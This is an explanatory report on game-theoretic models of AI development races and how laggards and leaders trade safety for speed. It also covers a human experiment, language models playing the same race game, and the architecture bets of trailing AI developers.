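*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones extend. Each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so going from full safety to none adds one point. The developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster depends only on that developer's safety level. At a level of 0.7, the AI works 70% of the time and causes a disaster 30% of the time.

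A developer gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by setting its own safety just below s − d, and winning is then worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader only if

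s − d > (1 − e)·s, which means s > d/e

The leader sets its safety level at d/e, the gap between the developers divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest level it can choose without provoking the laggard. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, its safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.6 would make the race completely safe. If the developers were level, both would drop all precautions and disaster would be certain.

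In this model, the developer that is behind never wins, but its presence keeps the leader from taking full precautions. A close competitor makes the race more dangerous than a distant one because the leader must give up more precautions to stay ahead.

### When luck can make the laggard win

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model. If a developer's score is k points higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is

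1 / (1 + exp(−m·k))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, the winner is random. If m is very large, the higher score almost always wins, as in the original model.

The developer that is behind now sometimes wins, so its own choice of safety matters. The table shows the equilibrium when enmity is 1, decisiveness is 5, and both developers know the gap between them.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
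|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 32% | 38% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 28% | 29% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 26% | 22% | 24% |

As the gap widens, the laggard takes fewer precautions and the leader takes more. At this level of enmity, a developer gains only if it wins and its system works. A small cut in safety raises the laggard's chance of winning by a larger proportion than the leader's, since the leader would probably win anyway. At a gap of 0.9, the laggard wins 22% of the time but accounts for more than two thirds of the danger.

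The overall chance of disaster still falls as the gap widens, because the leader usually wins and has become much more careful. A less hostile laggard is more careful too. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, a laggard that is 0.6 behind chooses a safety level of 74% instead of 28%, and the chance of disaster is about 4%.

### What each side knows about the gap

A developer that knows only its own capability has to guess whether it is behind. In the original model without luck, if capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, two such developers with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level equal to half their own capability. A developer with a capability of 0.2 assumes it is probably behind and chooses a safety level of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a developer that has a capability of 0.8 and assumes it is probably ahead.

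A race can become safer if the developers learn that the gap between them is large, and more dangerous if they learn that it is small. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8. If the leader doesn't know the laggard's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If both learn that the laggard's capability is 0.2, the leader raises its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If they learn that it is 0.7, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

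The next table averages over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two developers.

| What developers know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both | 67% | 42% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that once luck matters enough, developers are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous only if decisiveness is above about 6. Developers that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as those that know only their own, because a developer that might be ahead has less reason to take risks as if it were behind.

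The missile race of the 1950s has been used to illustrate the effect of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had raced while wrongly believing it was behind, and Khrushchev's boasts had encouraged it. But the number of missiles doesn't measure how many precautions the builders took, so the case supports the prediction about effort better than the one about safety.

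### The frustrated but capable laggard

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race in which a laggard can catch up and either side can deploy the technology before understanding it well. Each side's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. At level 3, the technology is completely safe and always works.

Before that, each side can wait or deploy. A leader at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better. A laggard at level 1 can build only the weaker version and doesn't understand it well. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. If both sides deploy, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e, the enmity,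 is less than 1. In a disaster, each side's payoff is −1.

Suppose that attempts have these results:

| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's only version | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Leader's weaker version | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Leader's most powerful version | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Suppose also that knowledge grows so slowly that the race will almost certainly end before anyone reaches level 3. If the laggard waits while the leader keeps trying its weaker version, the leader eventually wins 96% of the time and causes a disaster 4% of the time. The laggard's average loss from waiting is therefore 0.96e + 0.04, where e is enmity. If one of the laggard's attempts ends the race, the result is a disaster 60% of the time and a win 40% of the time, for an average loss of 0.6. The laggard should deploy only if enmity is above about 0.58.

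At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the chance of disaster is 4%. At 0.7, the laggard deploys, and the leader then does slightly better by switching to its most powerful version, because it may win before the laggard can try. The overall chance of disaster rises to 40%. If the laggard caught up to level 2, both sides would use the weaker version, which they would now understand, and the chance of disaster would fall back to 4%.

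A developer too far behind to have much chance of winning would need greater enmity to deploy. If its version won only 5% of the time and still caused a disaster 30% of the time, it would deploy only if enmity were above about 0.85.

Stafford and colleagues proved a general version of this result under certain conditions on the other risks and the speed of learning. When enmity is high and even the weaker technology is fairly effective, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie. When enmity or effectiveness is lower, the laggard doesn't deploy, so the danger rises if it catches up. When both are low enough, neither side deploys until the technology is safe. The first two results also hold if a disaster harms only the side that caused it, and if there are more than two competitors.

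They compare the dangerous laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a good chance of winning without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cheating. In Liu's model, a distant laggard drops out to save the cost of competing, whereas in their model it waits because trying would probably cause a disaster.

Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can bring a laggard back into the race. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the laggard can be content to wait if the riskiest kind of attempt causes a disaster 18% of the time. If safety research cuts that figure to 16%, both sides always deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall danger increases. At higher enmity, the laggard is more likely to be deploying already, so the same research is more likely to reduce the danger.

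Stafford and colleagues warn against treating these results as a general case for helping a hostile laggard to catch up, or for helping the leader to pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think that reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the size of the gap determines whether such a bargain can prevent a race.

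### A laggard that races while the leader waits

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady speed. The most advanced system creates a risk of disaster whenever its capability is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Progress involves no luck. Each firm earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's improves.

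They examine two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the laggard races but the leader may hold back. A leader that holds back keeps pace with safety research if its system is at the safe limit, and pauses if its system is beyond it. The leader may race some way past the limit before holding back, and in some positions it does better never to hold back. If the laggard catches up and the firms aren't too far beyond the safe limit, both wait for safety research to catch up if necessary, then keep pace with it.

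Whether firms race depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth they would give up by slowing down. Suppose that developing at full speed adds 20% a year to a firm's profit and takes 10% a year from its rival's, that safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, and that the hazard is the same however far development goes beyond the safe limit.

| Hazard beyond the safe limit | Pattern that can be an equilibrium |
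|---|---|
| below 5% a year | racing |
| 5% to 10% a year | racing or pacing |
| above 10% a year | pacing |

If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% if both slow to the pace of safety research. Slowing down together lowers growth by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard larger than that. A firm that slows down alone loses 10 points of growth, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profit.

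Whether the leader holds back depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is willing to wait if the laggard will then slow down too. If the laggard will keep racing, waiting only gives up the lead, and the leader's payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it races from the start. If safety research is far enough behind, the leader races forever no matter what the laggard does.

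Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that races in secret can build a lead before its rival responds. With the growth rates above, an interest rate of 15% and a hazard of 6% a year, two firms that are level could sustain pacing only if each found out about the other's progress within about two years. At a hazard of 5.2%, they would need to find out within about five months.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with two firms that are level and can stop only once. The first to stop falls behind for good if its rival continues. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they stop at a limited level of risk. If each finds out only after a delay, each would prefer to stop second, and if the delay is long enough, one equilibrium is for both to race until a disaster happens. The firms in this model take risks because they fear falling behind.

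### Whose recklessness counts?

In the pacing pattern, the laggard adds no danger by racing to repeat what its rival has already done safely, because the model assumes that the hazard depends only on the most advanced system. That assumption is plausible if the danger comes from reaching a level of capability for the first time, or if everyone can use the same safety research. It is less plausible if a laggard has to learn for itself how to control its systems.

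Suppose the laggard is two years behind in the example above. The leader develops at half speed and the laggard at full speed, so catching up takes four years. If the hazard depends only on the most advanced system, those four years are safe. But if the laggard's own safety knowledge is also behind, so that its system creates a hazard of 6% a year, the chance of a disaster before it catches up is about 21%. The leader can't prevent this by waiting. The laggard could avoid the hazard by slowing to half speed, but that would reduce its annual growth by 10 points, so it would probably stay at full speed.

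Sharing safety knowledge with the laggard would then help more than slowing down alone. In the calculation for *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard is also dangerous because it deploys something it doesn't yet understand.

Emery-Xu and colleagues studied an intermediate case in which both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions also protect a rival that may win. If enmity is 1 and neither side knows its own capability, each side chooses half as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally as it would if only the winner's counted. This holds as long as each would take less than full precautions when only the winner's count.

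*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe can begin at any of several competing laboratories. Each laboratory bears only part of the risk it creates, because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' businesses.

| Model | Who can cause the disaster | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | the winner | loses if both sides know the gap, but makes the leader less careful |
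| Emery-Xu and colleagues | the winner, or both sides in an extension | takes fewer precautions than the leader |
| Stafford and colleagues | anyone who deploys | waits, unless it is hostile and capable |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | the most advanced firm | races at full speed |
| Gan | any laboratory | no laggard, because all are equal |

### Models in which nobody is behind

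In Gan's model, competition can create danger even when nobody is behind. Three equal laboratories choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each wants to finish early because it discounts future income and because finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

In the main example, the laboratories spend half of their computing power on this research and pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. These figures assume that full-speed development is very dangerous, so they illustrate the incentive and aren't a forecast.

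If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, it chooses to fall behind. Its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. But Gan doesn't model a laboratory that starts behind, sees the gap and changes its plans. Each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole period, and Gan lists visible leads and strategies that change over time among the features that could alter the result.

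When the three laboratories are level, the formula for the prize implies that finishing a month earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning enough to raise its payoff by about 2.5%. The gain is about 2.1% for a laboratory a year behind two level rivals, because it would probably lose anyway. It is also about 2.1% for a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals, because it is already the favourite. A gap might therefore give both the leader and the laggard slightly less reason to hurry, although this calculation leaves out how each would respond to the other.

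*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also attributes danger to market structure. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A developer in a crowded industry may therefore cut corners because it has many rivals rather than because it is behind.

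### Cutting corners compared with choosing variance

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, as in a single-round contest, the laggard has less to lose than the leader. In a disaster, a leader that was sure to win loses a payoff of 1, but a laggard that was sure to be beaten loses only 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the leader. At an enmity of 0.7, the laggard loses less than a third as much as the leader. The laggard's hostility therefore has the same effect as a winner-take-all prize.

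Cutting safety is different from choosing a research method with more variable results. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, giving up precautions adds a known amount to a developer's score. This helps the leader as well as the laggard, so both cut corners when the gap is small, and a disaster is then most likely. In the basic contest model, the leader avoids extra variance at any gap, and a laggard that is barely behind has little reason to gamble, so a research gamble is least likely when the gap is small.

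None of these models lets a trailing developer choose an untested research method that might fail and waste its money. They therefore can't show whether a trailing developer would choose one, but they can suggest how that choice would affect safety. A method with more variable results makes the winner depend more on luck, which is like lowering the decisiveness of the race. Developers then gain less by cutting corners on safety.

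In the earlier race with a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the spread of luck would increase by two thirds if the laggard's new method reduced decisiveness from 5 to 3.

| | Decisiveness 5 | Decisiveness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 70% | 93% |
| Laggard's safety | 28% | 52% |
| Laggard's chance of winning | 29% | 36% |
| Chance that the leader wins and its system works | 50% | 59% |
| Chance of disaster | 42% | 22% |

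When the developer that is behind gambles on a new research method, the chance of disaster falls by almost half. Even the leader benefits, because it gains more from the added safety than it loses from its lower chance of winning. This holds only if the new method is no more dangerous than the old one. If the method's results are hard to predict because nobody understands the systems it produces, the same gamble could make the trailing developer's results more variable and increase the danger to everyone.

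## What did players do when they fell behind in a simulated AI race?

In models of AI races, each developer is assumed to work out its best choice. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play an online game as rival technology companies. They concluded that falling behind leads people to take more risk. The evidence for this is weak, and players who were behind in the game also had other reasons to choose the risky option.

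### The game

In each round, both players choose at the same time between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points in every round, as the table shows.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 points each. Both players can see each other's past choices, earnings and progress throughout the race.

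Unsafe development can lead to a setback, which wipes out everything a player has earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in four of nine rounds has a 27% chance of a setback. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer one, so a loser keeps the points earned in each round, however often they chose Unsafe.

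The setback harms only the player who chose Unsafe, so that choice doesn't create the danger to others that is the concern in AI races. The experiment measures how people treat their own earnings rather than other people's safety.

### What the planned tests found

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterwards. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles, to predict their choices during it.

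The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble didn't predict what they did in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10% treatment, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. South Africans made up 69% of the players in that treatment, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

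The researchers then ran an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. Exploratory results are less reliable than planned ones, because anyone who looks for many patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The estimate implies that a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe would have had about a 65% chance if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead.

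### Did falling behind make players choose Unsafe?

The estimated effect of a player's position is smaller. In the regression that most strongly supports the paper's title, the coefficient on race position is −0.296 for each step of lead, so a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when tied would have a 57% chance when one step behind. The p-value is 0.048, so if position made no difference, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time.

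That regression adjusts for each player's first-round choice. Without this adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, it is −0.286 (p = 0.064). The three estimates are similar in size, but only the first has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and only just.

All three also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The effect of position depended on the player's own last move, and this interaction was statistically clearer than the effect itself (p = 0.011 with the first-round adjustment and 0.016 without it). Adding the coefficients gives the estimates for the other situations. The table shows how much the odds of choosing Unsafe changed for each step a player was behind.

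| Previous round | With first-round adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +34% | +27% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +8% | +4% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −16% | −19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −19% | −22% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were therefore, if anything, less likely to choose it again when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han also estimated a single effect of position across all situations. By that estimate, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this could easily be due to chance.

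These estimates are hard to interpret because only the players' own choices create a gap. Each player advances one step a round plus half a step for every Unsafe choice, so a player is one step behind when their rival has chosen Unsafe two more times than they have. Players who responded to their rival's last move may also have responded to earlier ones. An apparent fear of falling behind could therefore be retaliation, or an expectation that the rival will choose Unsafe again.

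The same feature could also hide a real effect of falling behind. People who like the Unsafe option choose it often and so tend to be ahead, which makes leaders look bold even if falling behind does lead people to take more risks. The regressions adjust for a player's first and most recent choices, but not for all the choices in between. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results don't isolate the causal effect of one round's choice on the next.

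### What a laggard had to lose

Unsafe helps a laggard catch up because it is faster. It always moves a company exactly 1.5 steps, and luck matters only after the race, when it can take away earnings but can't change who won. In the contest models, by contrast, a wide spread of results helps the laggard because a lucky result may carry it past the leader.

Suppose eight rounds have passed and the maximum risk is 60%. The leader has chosen Unsafe four times and the laggard three times, and their choices differed in only one round. The laggard is half a step behind and has earned 10.6 points, while the leader has earned 12.4. The table shows their average final earnings if the ninth round is the last.

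| | Leader chooses Safe | Leader chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard chooses Safe | laggard 11.6, leader 83.2 | laggard 11.2, leader 76.5 |
| Laggard chooses Unsafe | 46.2 each | laggard 12.6, leader 76.3 |

The laggard does better with Unsafe whatever the leader does. If the leader chooses Safe, Unsafe produces a tie, which gives the laggard a 73% chance of keeping 63 points. Safe would have guaranteed 11.6 points, worth about 23 pence. If the leader also chooses Unsafe, the laggard still loses the race but earns 1.4 points more than with Safe, and faces no setback. A laggard who is a full step behind can't draw level in one round, so Unsafe just earns 1.4 extra points if the race then ends.

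The leader has about ten times as much to lose as the laggard. But choosing Safe could turn the leader's victory into a tie, so the leader should also choose Unsafe if the laggard is more than about 18% likely to do so. Two players who understood this round would both choose Unsafe, whoever was ahead.

Even a player with no hope of catching up would have a reason to choose Unsafe, because it pays more and only players who win or tie risk a setback. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one more Unsafe choice adds about 7 percentage points to that risk. If the choice didn't affect who won, the extra pay would be worth the extra risk for a player with the leader's record whose chance of winning was below about 17%.

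A player who is behind and chooses Unsafe may therefore want more speed or more pay, or may have noticed that losers never suffer a setback. None of these motives is a desire for more variance, because Unsafe raises that player's average earnings.

### Four simple strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, in which a simulated population uses four strategies. "Always Safe" and "Always Unsafe" make the same choice every round. "Conditionally Safe" begins with Safe and then copies the rival's previous choice, while "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" begins with Unsafe and then also copies the rival. Players tend to adopt strategies that earn more than their own, and they occasionally try one at random.

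When players respond strongly to differences in earnings, Always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe does badly at every level because a rival who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats it by half a step. In a nine-round race, that rival has only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%.

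At the highest risk, a player can score more on average by falling behind on purpose. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe one loses half a step in the first round and never catches up. Over a race of average length, the Conditionally Safe player loses but keeps 16.6 points. The Always Unsafe player wins but averages 11.8 points, because it ends up with 118.4 one time in ten and nothing otherwise.

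This version of the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%, whereas real players chose Unsafe more than half the time at every level. A version in which players respond only weakly to earnings fits better. Neither of the two copying strategies depends on the gap, although Fernández Domingos and Han treat them as rough substitutes for a rule that does. The model's fit is therefore not evidence that people react to being behind.

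### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game against copies of themselves. They first tested whether a model could follow the race, because a model can give a valid answer in every round without tracking whether it is ahead.

They ran this audit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always calculated the payoff for a single round correctly. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race from the history only 37% of the time, updated that state after a new round 22% of the time, and calculated expected earnings 17% of the time. Qwen wasn't one of the seven models that Pham and colleagues compared with people. The more capable of those seven would probably do much better,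 but the audit doesn't show which of them could track the gap.

The seven models behaved very differently. To see what influenced them, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each one's next choice from five facts, including the gap and both players' previous choices. They then measured how much each fact contributed to the prediction. The table shows the results for people and six of the models.

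| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Contribution of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% |

For people, the rival's previous choice contributed 48%, more than three times as much as the gap. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four rough types, and only 5.6% fell into the one they called "catch-up".

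The last column doesn't show whether a player chose Unsafe more or less often when behind, and its extreme values are misleading. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe so rarely that the statistical model identified those choices no better than guessing would. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two copies following this rule stay level, so the zero doesn't show what Claude Opus 5 would do if it fell behind.

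Races with three to five players do show a directional link between position and risk-taking, though Pham and colleagues analysed position for only two models. Some copies of the models received no description of their company's executive, while others were told that the executive liked taking risks.

| Model and instruction | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
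| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

When given no description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, as usually predicted. When given the description of a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe more often when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because the copies that choose Unsafe most often move into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices.

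The description of the executive affected choices far more than position in the race did. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested with six levels of risk-taking, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company used such a model to make decisions, rewriting the model's instructions could therefore change those decisions more than falling behind would.

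### A cleaner test

A better experiment would assign the gap at random, so that it didn't depend on either player's past choices. Kassab and Xie varied starting positions in their patent race, but their players could choose only how much effort to make. The rival could be a computer program that follows a fixed method announced in advance, so the player would have no reason to retaliate or guess its next move.

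The two methods should also give the same average progress and the same pay. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2020) came close to this in *Grind or Gamble?* by letting participants invest separately in a higher average result and in a wider spread of results. Participants invested more in spread when the winner took everything.

Suppose one round remains and the rival will move exactly one step. The player can do the same, or choose a method that has an equal chance of moving them zero or two steps. Nobody suffers a setback, and the prize of 100 is the only payment.

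| Position before the last round | Average winnings, steady method | Average winnings, variable method |
|---|---|---|
| One step behind | 0 | 25 |
| Level | 50 | 50 |
| One step ahead | 100 | 75 |

If people chose the variable method more often when the lottery put them behind, they would be seeking variance, because the method offers only a wider spread of results. Making the method slightly slower on average would show how much progress they would give up for that spread.

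A separate treatment could test whether falling behind makes people careless with others. The player would choose between two methods that offered the same progress and pay, but one would save the player a small fixed sum and sometimes destroy a bystander's earnings. The saving and the danger would be the same whether the player was ahead or behind, so if laggards chose the harmful method more often than leaders, it would have to be because being behind changed how they treated other people.

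## Do AI developers that are behind bet on untested methods?

AI companies aren't randomly assigned to lead or trail, so outsiders can only compare what companies in different positions have done. In late 2026, the most capable public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies trailing these three include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and xAI in the United States.

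Several trailing developers have bet on unproven designs, but so has at least one leader. Each of these bets seems like one that could also have made sense for a company that was ahead. The link between trailing and weak safety practices is clearer, though it may have causes unrelated to the race.

### How well the industry fits the theory

A competitor who is behind has the most reason to gamble when only first place is rewarded, the competitor knows the size of the gap, and a failed gamble does little harm. In AI, developers can make money without being first. According to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026), Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by April 2026 and its valuation had reached $18 billion, although its models trailed the leaders'. In July, Moonshot priced its next model, Kimi K3, at $15 per million tokens of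 output (a token is a word or part of one). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that this was not a discount price.

A company that earns money from quality as well as rank should gamble only if the bonus for being first is large. In the first worked example, the laggard's risky method lowers its average quality by 5 points but raises its chance of winning from 8% to 17%. If each point of quality brings in $20 million at any rank, the gamble costs $100 million in average sales, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus for first place is more than about $1.1 billion.

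Developers may expect a much larger bonus for coming first later on. If the first company to automate its own research could gain a permanent lead, second place would be worth far less than it is now. Current revenue doesn't show how many developers believe this.

A trailing developer can measure its distance from the leaders' public models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that it was about three to six months behind. But the gap depends on the test. Moonshot acknowledged when it announced Kimi K3 that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall, but K3 beat GPT 5.6 Sol 81 to 71 on one coding test and lost 73 to 68 on another.

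Leading developers also hold some systems back. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, describes models that their makers judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. A developer that is behind therefore can't be sure how far behind it is, which weakens its reason to gamble.

A developer that is behind can survive a failed bet if it can raise money. Moonshot raised more than $1.2 billion in its two latest funding rounds. MiniMax abandoned an unusual design in 2025 and then released a successor with a conventional one. It lost time and computing power but kept competing. Companies that failed completely would be harder to find.

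Developers that are behind can often catch up more easily by copying a method than by betting on an untested one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tests two methods of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. It compares Moonshot's published method with an alternative in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models using Moonshot's method scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics, so the team adopted it for an 80-billion-parameter model. Leading developers reveal less about how they build their best models, so those behind often copy each other.

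A developer can also train its own model on the answers a leader's model gives to many questions, a technique known as distillation. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

Copying a leader narrows the gap, but it also makes the two companies' results more closely correlated. Suppose copying cuts the gap from 10 points to 4 and raises the correlation from 0 to 0.9, with a standard deviation of 5 for each company's result. The laggard has a much better product, but its chance of finishing first falls from 8% to 4%. Copying then makes sense for a company that can do well in second place, but not for one that cares only about finishing first.

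### What the developers tried

Most of the bets that trailing developers have described concern attention. In full attention, the model compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Sparse attention uses only selected earlier tokens, sliding-window attention uses only recent ones, and linear attention condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. These three need less computation than full attention, but they can miss something important. A hybrid uses full attention in some layers of the model and one of these three in the others.

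| Developer | Position | What it tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | behind | hybrid with linear attention (2025) | reasoned poorly at large scale; MiniMax dropped it |
| MiniMax | behind | full attention and other established designs (2025) | worked, but was expensive for long texts |
| MiniMax | behind | sparse attention (2026) | matched full attention in a large test; MiniMax released it |
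| DeepSeek | behind | two new kinds of compressed attention (2026) | worked after unstable training; DeepSeek later simplified it |
| Moonshot | behind | hybrid with linear attention and new links between layers (2026) | came close to the leaders |
| Mistral | behind | a standard large model (2025) | matched other open models |
| OpenAI | leader | training models to reason at length (2024) | worked; rivals followed |

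MiniMax (2025) described its failed bet on hybrid attention in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Small hybrid models had seemed as good as full-attention models on the standard tests of the time, but larger ones had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning.

MiniMax then tried sliding windows for its next model, M2, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens in various configurations. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares the results with full attention. Scores on general knowledge were almost identical, at 85.6 and 85.5. But on one test with very long texts, sliding windows scored 72 and full attention scored 90, and MiniMax chose full attention.

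It also borrowed two designs that DeepSeek had used. The first, a fine-grained mixture of experts, divides much of the model into many small networks and uses only a few for each token. The second trains the model to predict several tokens at once.

In 2026, MiniMax again tried a method that needs less computing. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse with full attention in a 109-billion-parameter model, using 3 trillion training tokens. The two performed about equally well, but sparse attention needed 28 times less computing per token for attention when the text was a million tokens long. MiniMax used it in its next released model, M3. The test results better explain why MiniMax chose an unusual design, then a standard one, then another unusual one. Being behind can't explain these changes, because MiniMax was behind the leaders throughout.

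DeepSeek described the design of V4 as "bold", but it kept many components it had already tested to limit the risk. It also trained V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, with ordinary attention for the first trillion of 32 trillion tokens before switching to sparse attention. The models' errors still jumped repeatedly during training, and going back to an earlier state helped only for a while. DeepSeek found two techniques that kept training stable, without fully understanding why they worked. For a text of a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needed only 27% of the computing per token and 10% of the attention memory of the previous version.

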